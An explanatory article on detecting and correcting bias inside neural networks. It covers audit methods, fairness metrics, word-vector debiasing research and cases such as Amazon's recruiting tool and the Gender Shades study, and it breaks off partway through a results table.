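# Finding and Correcting Bias in Neural Networks by Examining Their Internals

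## How bias enters a neural network and what an internal audit examines

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a job application, into an output, such as a score, through a long series of multiplications and additions. A procedure called training uses examples to set the numbers it multiplies by, rather than programmers choosing them. A network can therefore end up treating some people or viewpoints worse than others even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to. Researchers call this bias when it is systematic rather than a one-off error.

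Since 2016, researchers have looked for bias inside networks as well as in their outputs, and have tried to remove it by changing the data, the training or the running model. Hiring is a common test case. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law on workplace discrimination. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) warns that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Examining the network's internals is one way to look for those reasons.

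### How a network computes

A network works only on numbers, so software first converts the input into a list of them. For a job application the list might hold years of experience, years out of work and a code for each college. In a language model, every word or fragment of a word gets its own list, often thousands of numbers long. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple bend to the total, for instance replacing any negative total with zero. The results from all the units form a new list, the layer's activations, which become the input to the next layer:

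$$a_l = \sigma(W_l\,a_{l-1} + b_l)$$

Here $a_l$ is the list of activations at layer $l$, $W_l$ is the table of weights, $b_l$ is the list of constants, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Language models also have components that combine information across words, but their activations are still lists of numbers that an auditor with access to the model's internals can record.

Suppose one unit has a weight of 0.5 on years of experience and −2 on years out of work. An applicant with six years' experience and one year out produces 3 − 2 = 1. A second year out brings the total to −1, which the unit's activation function turns into zero, so the later layers receive nothing from the unit. Sex is not an input, but if the women in the applicant pool have taken more career breaks than the men, the unit will respond differently to the two groups on average.

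Training starts from more or less random weights. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write its aim as finding the function $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}\,[J(f(x),y)]$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ the recorded answer for that input (its label), $J$ a penalty for getting the answer wrong, and $\hat{P}$ the distribution of examples in the training data. The software computes the gradient, which gives the amount by which the penalty would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this a great many times. The penalty is an average over the training examples, so errors on a small group cost little. It also compares the output with the recorded label, which may not be the truth.

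A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Its developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers. This later stage usually includes fairness training, which is meant to stop biased answers and decisions.

### The routes by which bias enters

Suresh and Guttag describe two engineers who try the same remedy for bias. The first finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. Her data has too few women, so she collects pictures of women until she has as many as she has of men, and the detector gets better at women's faces. Her colleague's model predicts how suitable job candidates are, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it seldom picks women. He also collects many more samples of women, but nothing changes because the ratings are slanted and the new ones, which come from the same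 source, carry the same slant. Suresh and Guttag use a sampling function $s$ for who gets into the data and a separate function $t$ for how the quality that matters becomes the recorded label. The second engineer's remedy failed because it adjusted $s$ when the fault was in $t$.

ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, had the same problem as the smile detector, on a large scale. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on them did worse at categories such as "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. Representative sampling only partly solves the problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will also make up 5% of the sample, and the network may still have too few examples to fit that group well.

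The slanted ratings are an example of algorithms inheriting the prejudices of earlier decision makers, which Barocas and Selbst describe in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). If a manager underrated women for ten years, a network that reproduces those ratings is working well by the standard of its training. Accurate records can also be a poor guide. In 2018, women headed 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Better measurement will not settle whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same proportion of women, because that is a question about values.

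A developer also has to decide what the network should predict, and the available records rarely measure exactly what matters. A college that wants successful students may use grade averages to measure success, and a police force that wants to know about crime may use arrests, which depend partly on where officers patrol. If supervisors watch one group of factory workers more closely, they will record more of its mistakes, which then seem to justify watching the group even more closely.

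Deleting the protected attribute (a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment) from a network's inputs is an obvious but weak way to prevent bias. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and explain that it fails because other inputs encode the same information. A name, a postcode or a college can be a proxy, meaning an input that reveals an attribute such as race or sex. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, likewise holds that blocking protected categories rarely protects anyone. An auditor can estimate how much the remaining inputs reveal by training a separate classifier to guess the attribute from them. If the classifier guesses well, the network could in principle do the same.

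Deciding which proxies to remove is harder, because many also carry information that an employer may fairly want. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that there is no obvious level of correlation at which an input becomes worrying, or level of relevance at which it becomes acceptable despite that correlation.

Bias can also enter a language model through the written instructions given to the people who rate its answers, and through those raters' own habits. Training on the ratings passes both on to the model. For example, an instruction to prefer "professional" English could lead raters to mark down a dialect that one ethnic group speaks more than others. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that knowing a system learned from an unrepresentative set of people can suggest to an auditor which social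 biases to look for.

Bias can also enter after training. A company that deploys a language model often places hidden instructions before the user's message. An instruction to favour applicants who would "fit the team" may shift the model's decisions without changing any weights. An auditor who has the weights but not these instructions is examining a different system from the one that assesses applicants.

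### Prejudice, carelessness and what outputs leave open

Bias can enter by any of these routes without a prejudiced developer, though such a developer could also use them deliberately, for instance by choosing a proxy on purpose. A team that defines a good candidate by the last decade's hires, because that data was easy to get, can produce the same selections as a team that wanted to hire fewer women. Whether the bias was intended matters for blame and sometimes in law, and most of the evidence about intent is outside the network, in design documents, data sets and the developer's earlier test results. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have this material partly because it can help trace a risk to a deliberate choice.

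Auditors can seldom tell from outputs alone how bias entered a network, and Hardt and colleagues give a formal reason. They call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the joint statistics of the true outcome, the prediction and the protected attribute. Quite different causal arrangements, some intuitively fair and some not, can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can distinguish them. For example, two firms might each hire 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. One firm's network penalises career breaks, while the other's ignores them and reproduces the ratings of a biased manager. The first firm needs to reconsider an input and the second needs new labels, but their hiring figures are the same. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) adds that an experiment can measure a harmful difference between groups without establishing its cause, and that cause is an element of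 the legal argument.

### Two meanings of "internal audit"

"Internal audit" can mean either an examination by the organisation that built the system or an examination of the network's internals. In practice the two overlap, because when a developer keeps a model's weights secret, only its own staff can examine the internals. But an employee may test only the outputs, and an academic can examine the internals of any model whose weights are public.

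*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes internal auditing as an organisational process. Before launch, a dedicated team of employees checks a product against the company's declared principles, in a process that is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and its findings can lead the company to abandon the product. Outside auditors tend to arrive after a system has harmed people, and often have access only to its outputs. Employees can also examine the training data and intermediate versions of the model. The obvious weakness is that they report mainly to their employer. As of January 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, developers did most evaluations of proprietary systems in-house and disclosed methods and outcomes selectively.

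A black-box audit uses only a system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also uses the network's weights, activations or gradients. Casper and colleagues place various degrees of grey-box access between the two, and add a separate category, outside-the-box access, for training data, source code, documentation and similar material. This last category matters a good deal for bias because most of the routes described above begin in the data or in somebody's decision, and the weights contain only the result.

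They give several reasons not to rely on black-box audits. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. Asking a language model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations tend not to match the computation that produced the answer.

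Sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views, illustrates the value of access to a model's internals. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which the model treats them alike. With the activations, the auditor can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the user's politics. If such classifiers fail, the model probably has no information on which to base different treatment, which is stronger evidence than a collection of examples. It isn't conclusive, because a more complex classifier might have succeeded. A successful probe is much weaker evidence that the model does treat users differently, because the information is present in the activations but the model may not use it in its decisions.

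*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because outputs are what the system actually does, the method works with any network design, and repeated queries are straightforward to run. It adds that white-box access typically doesn't include the training data. Hardt and colleagues object that once an auditor goes beyond output statistics, the verdict depends on subjective interpretation or on causal assumptions about particular inputs. That objection has some force against an auditor who only inspects a network and offers an explanation of it, but less against one who changes an activation and records the effect on the decision.

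### Measuring unequal decisions

Black-box auditors can also run experiments. In a matched-pair test, the auditor submits two applications that differ only in a sign of a protected attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. A consistent difference over many pairs means that the sign affected the decision. This goes further than an oblivious test because the auditor chooses the inputs instead of tabulating decisions on whatever applications arrive. However, a first name may hint at age or social class as well as race, and a network that penalises career breaks will pass the test if both applications show the same break.

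To catch the effect of career breaks, the auditor has to compare groups of real applicants. The adverse impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, group B's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in the EEOC (1978) guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.80), such as this one, as evidence of adverse impact.

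The same guidelines caution against relying on differences, such as this one, that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, groups of this size would still differ by ten points or more about 15% of the time. If the counts were 400 of 1,000 and 300 of 1,000, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

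Demographic parity demands equal selection rates, which means a ratio of exactly 1. With $\hat{Y}=1$ for "selected" and $G$ for the applicant's group, the condition is

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy this by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages matched. Their alternative, equalised odds, brings in the true outcome $Y$, here whether the applicant is qualified:

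$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

In words, qualified applicants have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to, and so do unqualified applicants.

Parity and equalised odds conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people. For example, 40 of the 100 applicants in group A might be qualified, and 30 of the 100 in group B.

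| Selection rule | Selected, A / B | Impact ratio | Share of qualified selected, A / B | Share of unqualified selected, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the qualified | 40 / 30 | 0.75 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Parity by adding 10 from B | 40 / 40 | 1.00 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 14% |
| Parity by dropping 10 from A | 30 / 30 | 1.00 | 75% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Imperfect screen, equal error rates | 38 / 31 | 0.82 | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% |

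The perfect screen, which selects exactly the qualified applicants, satisfies equalised odds but fails the four-fifths rule. Both ways of reaching parity break equalised odds, either by selecting unqualified people from B or by rejecting qualified people from A. The imperfect screen makes more mistakes than the perfect one but spreads them evenly across the two groups, and it passes the four-fifths rule.

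A little algebra shows that no cleverer rule escapes. Write $p$ for a group's base rate, $T$ for the share of qualified applicants selected and $F$ for the share of unqualified applicants selected. The group's selection rate is $Tp + F(1-p)$. If $T$ and $F$ are the same for both groups, as equalised odds demands, the selection rates differ by

$$(T - F)(p_A - p_B)$$

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if $T = F$. A screen with $T = F$ is useless because it picks qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Other measures conflict too. The imperfect screen has equal error rates in both groups, but 84% of the people it selects from A are qualified, compared with 77% of those it selects from B.

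All of this assumes the labels are correct. Suppose instead that 40 people in each group could do the job, but a manager's ratings overlooked 10 of them in group B. The rule that seemed perfect now rejects a quarter of B's qualified applicants and none of A's, and equal selection rates would have been the right answer. The choice of measure therefore depends on how the bias got in, which an auditor can't determine from the recorded ratings and hires because they are the same in both cases.

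US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A matched-pair test checks for disparate treatment, while a low adverse impact ratio is a first sign of disparate impact. The disparate-impact doctrine is now in dispute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), called the EEOC guidelines unconstitutional while they were still in effect.

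Correcting disparate impact can conflict with the rule against disparate treatment. Hardt and colleagues correct a finished score by setting different cut-offs for different groups, so the system must know each applicant's group when it decides. Cofone calls this conflict a paradox, because a system must ignore protected attributes to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact. Cofone's solution is to alter the data before training.

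## Gender bias in word vectors and the limits of the first corrections, 2016 to 2019

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents one word. In the mid-2010s, programs for tasks such as web search and reading CVs often used ready-made vectors from public collections, so any bias in a collection could pass into every program that used it. Much of the early research on bias inside neural networks started with these collections.

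### How programs learn word vectors

One common method, skip-gram, trains a small network to guess which words will appear near a given word. *Exploring phrase-compositionality in skip-gram models* (2016) gives the network's estimate of the probability that word $c$ will appear near word $w$ as

$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k \cdot v_w)}$$

Here $v_w$ is the vector for $w$, and $u_c$ is a second vector for $c$, used when $c$ is a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, so the estimate is high when they point in similar directions. Training adjusts the vectors so that words that occur together get higher estimates. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and is slow to compute. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) therefore introduced negative sampling,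 which trains the network only to tell real neighbours from a few randomly drawn words. GloVe, another popular method, uses counts of the words that occur within a ten-word window.

With either method, two words get similar vectors if they appear near similar words, even if they seldom appear side by side. The vectors can therefore pick up stereotypes that simply counting how often words appear together would miss. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because people tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male".

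Closeness here means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the dot product. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic. When "computer programmer" replaced "king", the same arithmetic gave "homemaker".

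### Finding a gender direction and removing it

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word vectors of 300 numbers each, which Google had trained on news articles. They looked for a gender direction, a line through the space of vectors along which words vary from male to female. A single pair such as "man" and "woman" is unreliable, since "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. So they took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the line along which a set of points varies most, and found that one line accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They called the vector of length 1 along this line $g$.

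The dot product $w \cdot g$, a word's projection on the line, measures how far the word leans towards one gender. A simpler version of the line, from "he" to "she", put "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the female extreme of a list of occupations and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male extreme. The ordering had a correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, and of 0.81 with the ordering in a set of GloVe vectors trained on web pages. For a whole set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias as

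$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

where a smaller $c$ makes the measure stricter about slight leanings. With $c = 1$, the average for 327 occupations was 0.08. That is not a large number, given that a randomly chosen direction in 300 dimensions would score about 0.05. The match with the raters' stereotypes is better evidence that the line has to do with gender.

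The correction begins with a list of words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "brother". The researchers picked 218 by hand and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 across the full vocabulary of three million. They treated everything else as neutral. The neutralise step subtracts each neutral word's gender component and stretches what remains back to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w \cdot g)\,g\|}$$

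The equalise step then adjusts pairs such as "she" and "he" so that they differ only in gender. If $\mu$ is the average of the pair and $\nu = \mu - (\mu \cdot g)\,g$ is that average without its gender component, the two new vectors are

$$\nu + \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\;g \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu - \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

An invented example with two numbers per word shows why both steps are necessary. The first number is the gender component, where positive means female, and the second represents everything else.

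| | Original | After neutralising "nurse" | After equalising "she" and "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| she | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.71, 0.70) |
| he | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.71, 0.70) |
| Similarity of nurse to she | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Similarity of nurse to he | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Neutralising alone overcorrects, leaving "nurse" closer to "he", because "he" has a larger second component than "she". Equalising gives both pronouns the same second component, 0.70, so any neutral word is equally close to the two. But it also removes a pair's other differences. Unlike "grandmother", "grandfather" can mean to exempt something from a new regulation, and equalising erases this distinction. A variant that kept more of the original distances removed less of the bias.

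To test the correction, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 pairs of words related in the way that "she" is to "he", and asked ten crowd workers whether each pair reflected a gender stereotype. The share of pairs that most workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% before the correction to 6% after it. The corrected vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and still produced legitimate pairs such as ovarian cancer and prostate cancer. Scores on three standard tests of vector quality changed by less than half a point. The researchers concluded that programs could use the corrected vectors "without amplifying gender bias", although they had not measured bias in any program that used them.

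Analogies proved to be an unreliable measure of bias. The usual solver excludes the word it started from, so it can't answer "doctor" when asked "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", however fair the vectors are. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argued that choices of this kind had exaggerated some biases and perhaps hidden others, though they didn't dispute that the vectors contain human biases. The projection on $g$ doesn't depend on an analogy solver, and it became the field's standard measure. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that none of the hundreds or thousands of papers on word vectors before 2016 had recognised how sexist the vectors were. Afterwards, researchers could treat gender bias as a quantity with a location inside the model, and it seemed that a short calculation could delete it.

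### The word embedding association test

Psychologists measure unspoken associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when "flower" words share a key with "pleasant" words than when "insect" words do. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), replaced reaction time with the cosine between vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (say, science words and arts words), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (male words and female words). It first computes how much closer each target word $w$ is to $A$ than to $B$:

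$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)$$

The effect size compares the two target sets:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y, A, B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w, A, B)}$$

If science words are on average 0.05 closer to male words, arts words are 0.05 closer to female words, and the standard deviation over all the target words is 0.08, then $d$ = 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25, out of a maximum of 2. Dividing all these figures by ten would leave $d$ unchanged, so a high score means that the two sets separate cleanly, but the gap between them may still be small.

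Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from earlier psychological studies so that they could not choose words to suit the result. They ran ten tests on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, then repeated them on the Google News vectors. Some of the effect sizes were:

| Association tested | People | GloVe, web text | word2vec, Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
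| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The human and vector figures are on different scales because the "subjects" of the vector test are words rather than people. The direction of the effect can still be compared, and it matched the human results in all ten tests on the web vectors. The age effect disappeared in the Google News vectors, where many of the names were rare.

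Caliskan and colleagues also compared the vectors with official statistics. Across 50 occupations, the gender association of an occupation's vector had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census records was 0.84. Caliskan told Popular Science, in *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, that the occupation result was "very very surprising".

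Deleting bias is complicated because the closeness of "nurse" to "woman" is partly an accurate record of who works as a nurse, and nothing in the vector separates that record from prejudice. In a 2016 draft of their study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan argued that a bias can be identified as prejudice only by its consequences, so no algorithm can remove prejudice without knowledge of the society concerned. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that gender associations might be useful statistics in some applications, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

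The study also weakened the assumption that a neutral procedure gives a neutral result. The associations came from ordinary text, and nobody had labelled any names as pleasant or unpleasant, so hiring more careful programmers or publishing the code would not have prevented them.

WEAT measures only relative association, so it can give a high score for young names over old ones even when both are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The result also depends heavily on the choice of words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and that with contrived attribute lists almost any word can appear gender-biased relative to another. Caliskan and colleagues borrowed their lists, which gives some protection against deliberate contrivance, but other users of the test could choose their own.

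### Recovering the gender that the correction removed

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether correction had removed gender from word vectors or only from the direction used to measure it. They examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' corrected vectors and GN-GloVe, whose developers had changed the training itself to concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector, which users could then drop. For both sets, Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition and used the uncorrected vectors to determine whether each remaining word had originally leaned male or female.

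Gonen and Goldberg first took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and had a program sort them into two clusters based only on how close their vectors were. With Bolukbasi and colleagues' corrected vectors, the clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before correction. Next they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others.

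| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues, before / after | GN-GloVe, ordinary GloVe / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching original gender | 99.9% / 92.5% | 100% / 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% / 88.88% | 98.65% / 96.53% |
| Correlation of original bias with share of male-leaning neighbours | 0.741 / 0.686 | 0.773 / 0.736 |

Guessing would score 50% on the classifier test. The last row shows a new measure of bias, the proportion of a word's nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

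The reason is that the correction changes one component out of 300 and leaves most distances between words nearly as they were. Bolukbasi and colleagues' own formula for indirect bias makes this easy to check. It computes the share of the similarity between two words, $w$ and $v$, that disappears when their gender components do:

$$\beta(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v - \dfrac{w_\perp \cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w \cdot v}$$

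where $w_\perp$ is $w$ without its gender component. Take two close neighbours with a similarity of 0.6 and gender components of 0.2 each. Neutralising them brings their similarity to (0.6 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 0.58, a loss of 3%. If their similarity had been only 0.1, it would have dropped to about 0.06, a loss of more than a third. Bolukbasi and colleagues had illustrated indirect bias with "receptionist" and "softball", a pair for which $\beta$ was 67%, and after correction "receptionist" did move down the list of occupations nearest to "softball". Pairs like that one gain most from the correction. A word's closest neighbours, which Gonen and Goldberg counted, hardly move.

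Gonen and Goldberg wrote that the gender direction provides a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". They thought the closeness of "nurse" to "she" was unlikely to make an application discriminate. They saw a more realistic danger in a CV classifier that learned from past decisions to mark down some female-leaning words, then did the same to other words with similar vectors, so that the words acted as proxies for gender.

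The accuracy figures come from the most strongly gendered words, so they probably overstate how accurately gender could be recovered for an average word. Some of the clustering may also have causes other than stereotypes. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but their vectors would be close together even without stereotypes. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* supported the correction by showing mathematically that, under certain conditions, removing the gender direction is equivalent to training on text that is unbiased with respect to the words that define the direction. This guarantee covers "she" and "he" but not "receptionist", so it is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's findings.

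After 2019, a low projection on the gender direction was no longer good evidence that gender information had been removed from word vectors. Researchers began to ask whether any classifier could recover that information, and later erasure methods were designed to prevent a whole class of probes from doing so.

### Whether bias in vectors predicts bias in applications

Most of this work assumed that reducing bias in word vectors would reduce bias in the programs that used them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study that had confirmed this, although they counted 34 papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its extension to sentences. They made vectors more or less biased, either by removing some stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving selected words closer together or further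 apart after training. They left out Bolukbasi and colleagues' method because, given Gonen and Goldberg's results, they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing how the programs behaved.

The researchers used each set of vectors in one of two kinds of program. One worked out which person a pronoun refers to, and the other detected hate speech in English or Spanish. They tested the first kind on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and compared its accuracy when the pronoun fitted the stereotype with its accuracy when it didn't. For the second kind, they compared its accuracy on abuse aimed at different groups.

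Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT had no consistent relationship with bias in applications. For the pronoun program, the two had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec vectors and none with fastText, a method that builds word vectors from fragments of words. For English hate speech, WEAT correlated positively with the gap in detection rates when the vectors were altered one way and negatively when they were altered the other way. Before any alteration, the fastText program's hate speech flags were correct ten percentage points more often for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women. With word2vec, they were correct four points more often for tweets aimed at women. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised engineers to test the application itself.

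The word lists may explain part of the failure. One of the WEAT tests used concerned mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias concerns occupations. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with WEAT lists drawn from the application's own test data. For the pronoun program, the correlations rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists. However, Katô and Miyao had also altered the vectors using expanded versions of the matching lists, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. For hate speech, the correlations stayed weak even with matched lists, perhaps because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun program still did better on stereotyped sentences, by about 0.1 on an accuracy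 scale from 0 to 1.

Measures of internal bias also depend on the data used to compute them in language models, whose word vectors change with the surrounding sentence. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application when both were measured on the same data set. When the internal measure was computed on WinoBias instead, it explained 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias.

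An auditor who finds a gender association in a model's vectors therefore has a reason to test the model's decisions, but can't tell from the association alone whether or how much it affects them. A model that shows no bias on a standard word list may still be biased. Researchers still dispute how far this applies to current systems. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) argues that the early negative results came mainly from fixed word vectors and from tasks unlike the decisions that language models now make. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measures inside and outside the model and found that bias from the first stage of training can carry over into later tasks. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title for language models, and association tests on chatbots have raised the question again.

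## Failures in deployed systems and the first company audits, 2018 to 2021

Three cases had already exposed bias in systems that companies built for real decisions before Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised engineers to test the application itself. A recruiting tool at Amazon learned from ten years of mostly male CVs. Face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. A program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care predicted how much each patient's care would cost instead of how ill the patient was.

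IBM and Face++ described their software as deep learning, or neural networks with many layers. The published accounts of the Amazon and health-care systems don't include the type of model, but both systems learned from past records, and a neural network trained on the same records could develop the same faults.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon began building programs to read CVs and rate each candidate from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report based on anonymous interviews with five people who knew the project. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The CVs covered ten years, and most came from men.

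By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

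Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), explained that a tool that looks for CVs resembling those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Even if Amazon had judged every past applicant fairly, such a tool could mark down CVs containing the word "women's" because the word was rare in the training data. If managers had also underrated women, the labels would have been a second source of bias.

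Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. Verbs such as "executed" could still signal gender, and few people would think to put them on a list of gendered words. Gonen and Goldberg later found the same problem in word vectors.

Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned almost random results. It is unclear how many applicants the tool harmed. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

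Amazon's reputation suffered more than a year after the project had ended. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, a campaign group's summary of the case, calls it a "botched experiment" and an example of how AI can entrench human biases. Legal consequences seemed remote in 2018. Goodman and other critics acknowledged to Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be extremely difficult, since applicants might never learn that a program had assessed them. Applicants have since brought such cases.

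### Face classifiers and darker-skinned women

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. Existing test collections were poorly suited to comparing skin types because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. So they assembled official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments have many women. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers treated the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

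They ran the photographs through the three companies' software in April and May 2017. The last two columns below give the gap, in percentage points, between the groups on which each system did best and worst, in that test and in a repeat test in August 2018.

| System | Darker women, error | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
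| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
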